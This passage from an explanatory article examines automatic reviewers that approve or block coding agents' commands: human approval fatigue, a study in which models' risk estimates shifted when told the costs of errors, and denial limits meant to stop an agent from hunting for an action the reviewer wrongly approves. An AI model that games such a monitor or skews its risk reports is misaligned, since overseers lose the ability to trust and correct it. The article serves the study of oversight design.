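People and models can miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, or 5.2%. The count is small, but it suggests that a tired human helps least with the commands that the reviewer misses. Willison would rather rely on a sandbox that restricts access to files and network connections by fixed rules. A sandbox doesn't depend on a model's interpretation of what the user said, though it can't judge whether the user consented to an action.

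### Keeping the prediction apart from the policy

Kudum and colleagues were mainly interested in a further separation, between estimating a risk and deciding how to respond. Auto mode and Auto-review use one model for both.

Suppose a reviewer estimates a 20% chance that a patch will fail. Let C_FA be the loss from accepting a bad patch and C_FR the loss from rejecting a good one. The company minimizes its expected loss by rejecting a patch when its chance of failure is at least C_FR/(C_FA + C_FR). If the losses are equal, this threshold is 50%, and the company should accept the patch. If the loss from accepting a bad patch is ten times the loss from rejecting a good one, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%, and the company should reject it. The reviewer's estimate should be 20% in both cases, because the losses don't affect the patch's chance of failing.

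When Kudum and colleagues replaced equal costs in the prompt with the ten-to-one costs and the matching threshold, the models' reported probabilities for the same patch changed by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the model. DeepSeek's change may have been only the usual variation between repeated answers. On average, three of the four models reported lower risks when the prompt gave bad patches a higher cost, which made them more likely to accept patches.

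The resulting decisions were worse than rejecting every patch. Each coding problem in the test had one good patch and one bad one, so rejecting both incurred a penalty of 1 per problem. The models' decisions under the ten-to-one prompt incurred penalties of between 1.37 and 3.74. The researchers then used ordinary code to apply the same ten-to-one rule to the probabilities the models had given under equal penalties, and the penalty fell to between 1.00 and 1.13.

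Nearly all of this improvement came from rejecting more patches. When the researchers separated the stages completely, so the model never received the penalties, the system accepted 58–68% of patches under equal penalties and did slightly better than the reviewer's estimates alone. Under ten-to-one penalties, it accepted none. Separation stopped the policy from distorting the estimates, but the estimates were too poor to identify any patch safe enough to accept.

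The result favours Drexler's arrangement, with some reservations about applying it to coding agents. A patch either passes its tests or fails them, but a user's approval also depends on how bad the consequences would be. The owner of the full disk, for example, rates deleting her projects at 0.10 partly because losing them would be so bad. A developer could still ask one model for narrower estimates, such as the chance that the user authorised this deletion and the chance that another copy exists, and combine them with a fixed rule. If the reviewer then misread "clean up the PR", the developer would see a high estimate for consent in the record and know which part to repair.

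### When people stop reviewing

Automatic review reduces approval fatigue because people get fewer approval requests, but it also leads them to watch the agent less. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says he usually has three or four sessions running in parallel and checks in when he needs to. He still reviews by hand when the agent's work affects other teams. This is reasonable as long as he recognises which work needs his attention.

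Anthropic describes auto mode in its documentation as unsuitable "as a replacement for review on sensitive operations", and in the August announcement it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But according to Anthropic, new terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default on every plan, except in organisations with its configuration for American health-privacy law.

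On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The company says its testing improved auto mode across all its products, but it has published data only for Claude Code. A programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but someone who uses a general app to send messages or change a booking may have no similar way to undo the action. That person may also be less able to recognise a risky action when the app asks for approval.

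Both products return to the person after repeated denials. Auto mode does so after three in a row or twenty in a session, and Auto-review interrupts the agent after three in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. These limits give the agent fewer chances to find an action that the reviewer wrongly approves. But they depend on denials, whereas Drexler's recourse rule would consult a person when the model predicts that she would care but cannot predict her answer. When a reviewer wrongly infers consent, it approves the action, which doesn't count toward either limit.

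Users can also require a prompt for particular commands, such as every push to a shared repository, whatever the reviewer would decide. The testers lapsed late in a session, which suggests that users may pay more attention to a few such prompts than to hundreds. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of that difference may have nothing to do with fatigue, because a plan gives the user more to disagree with than a single command does.
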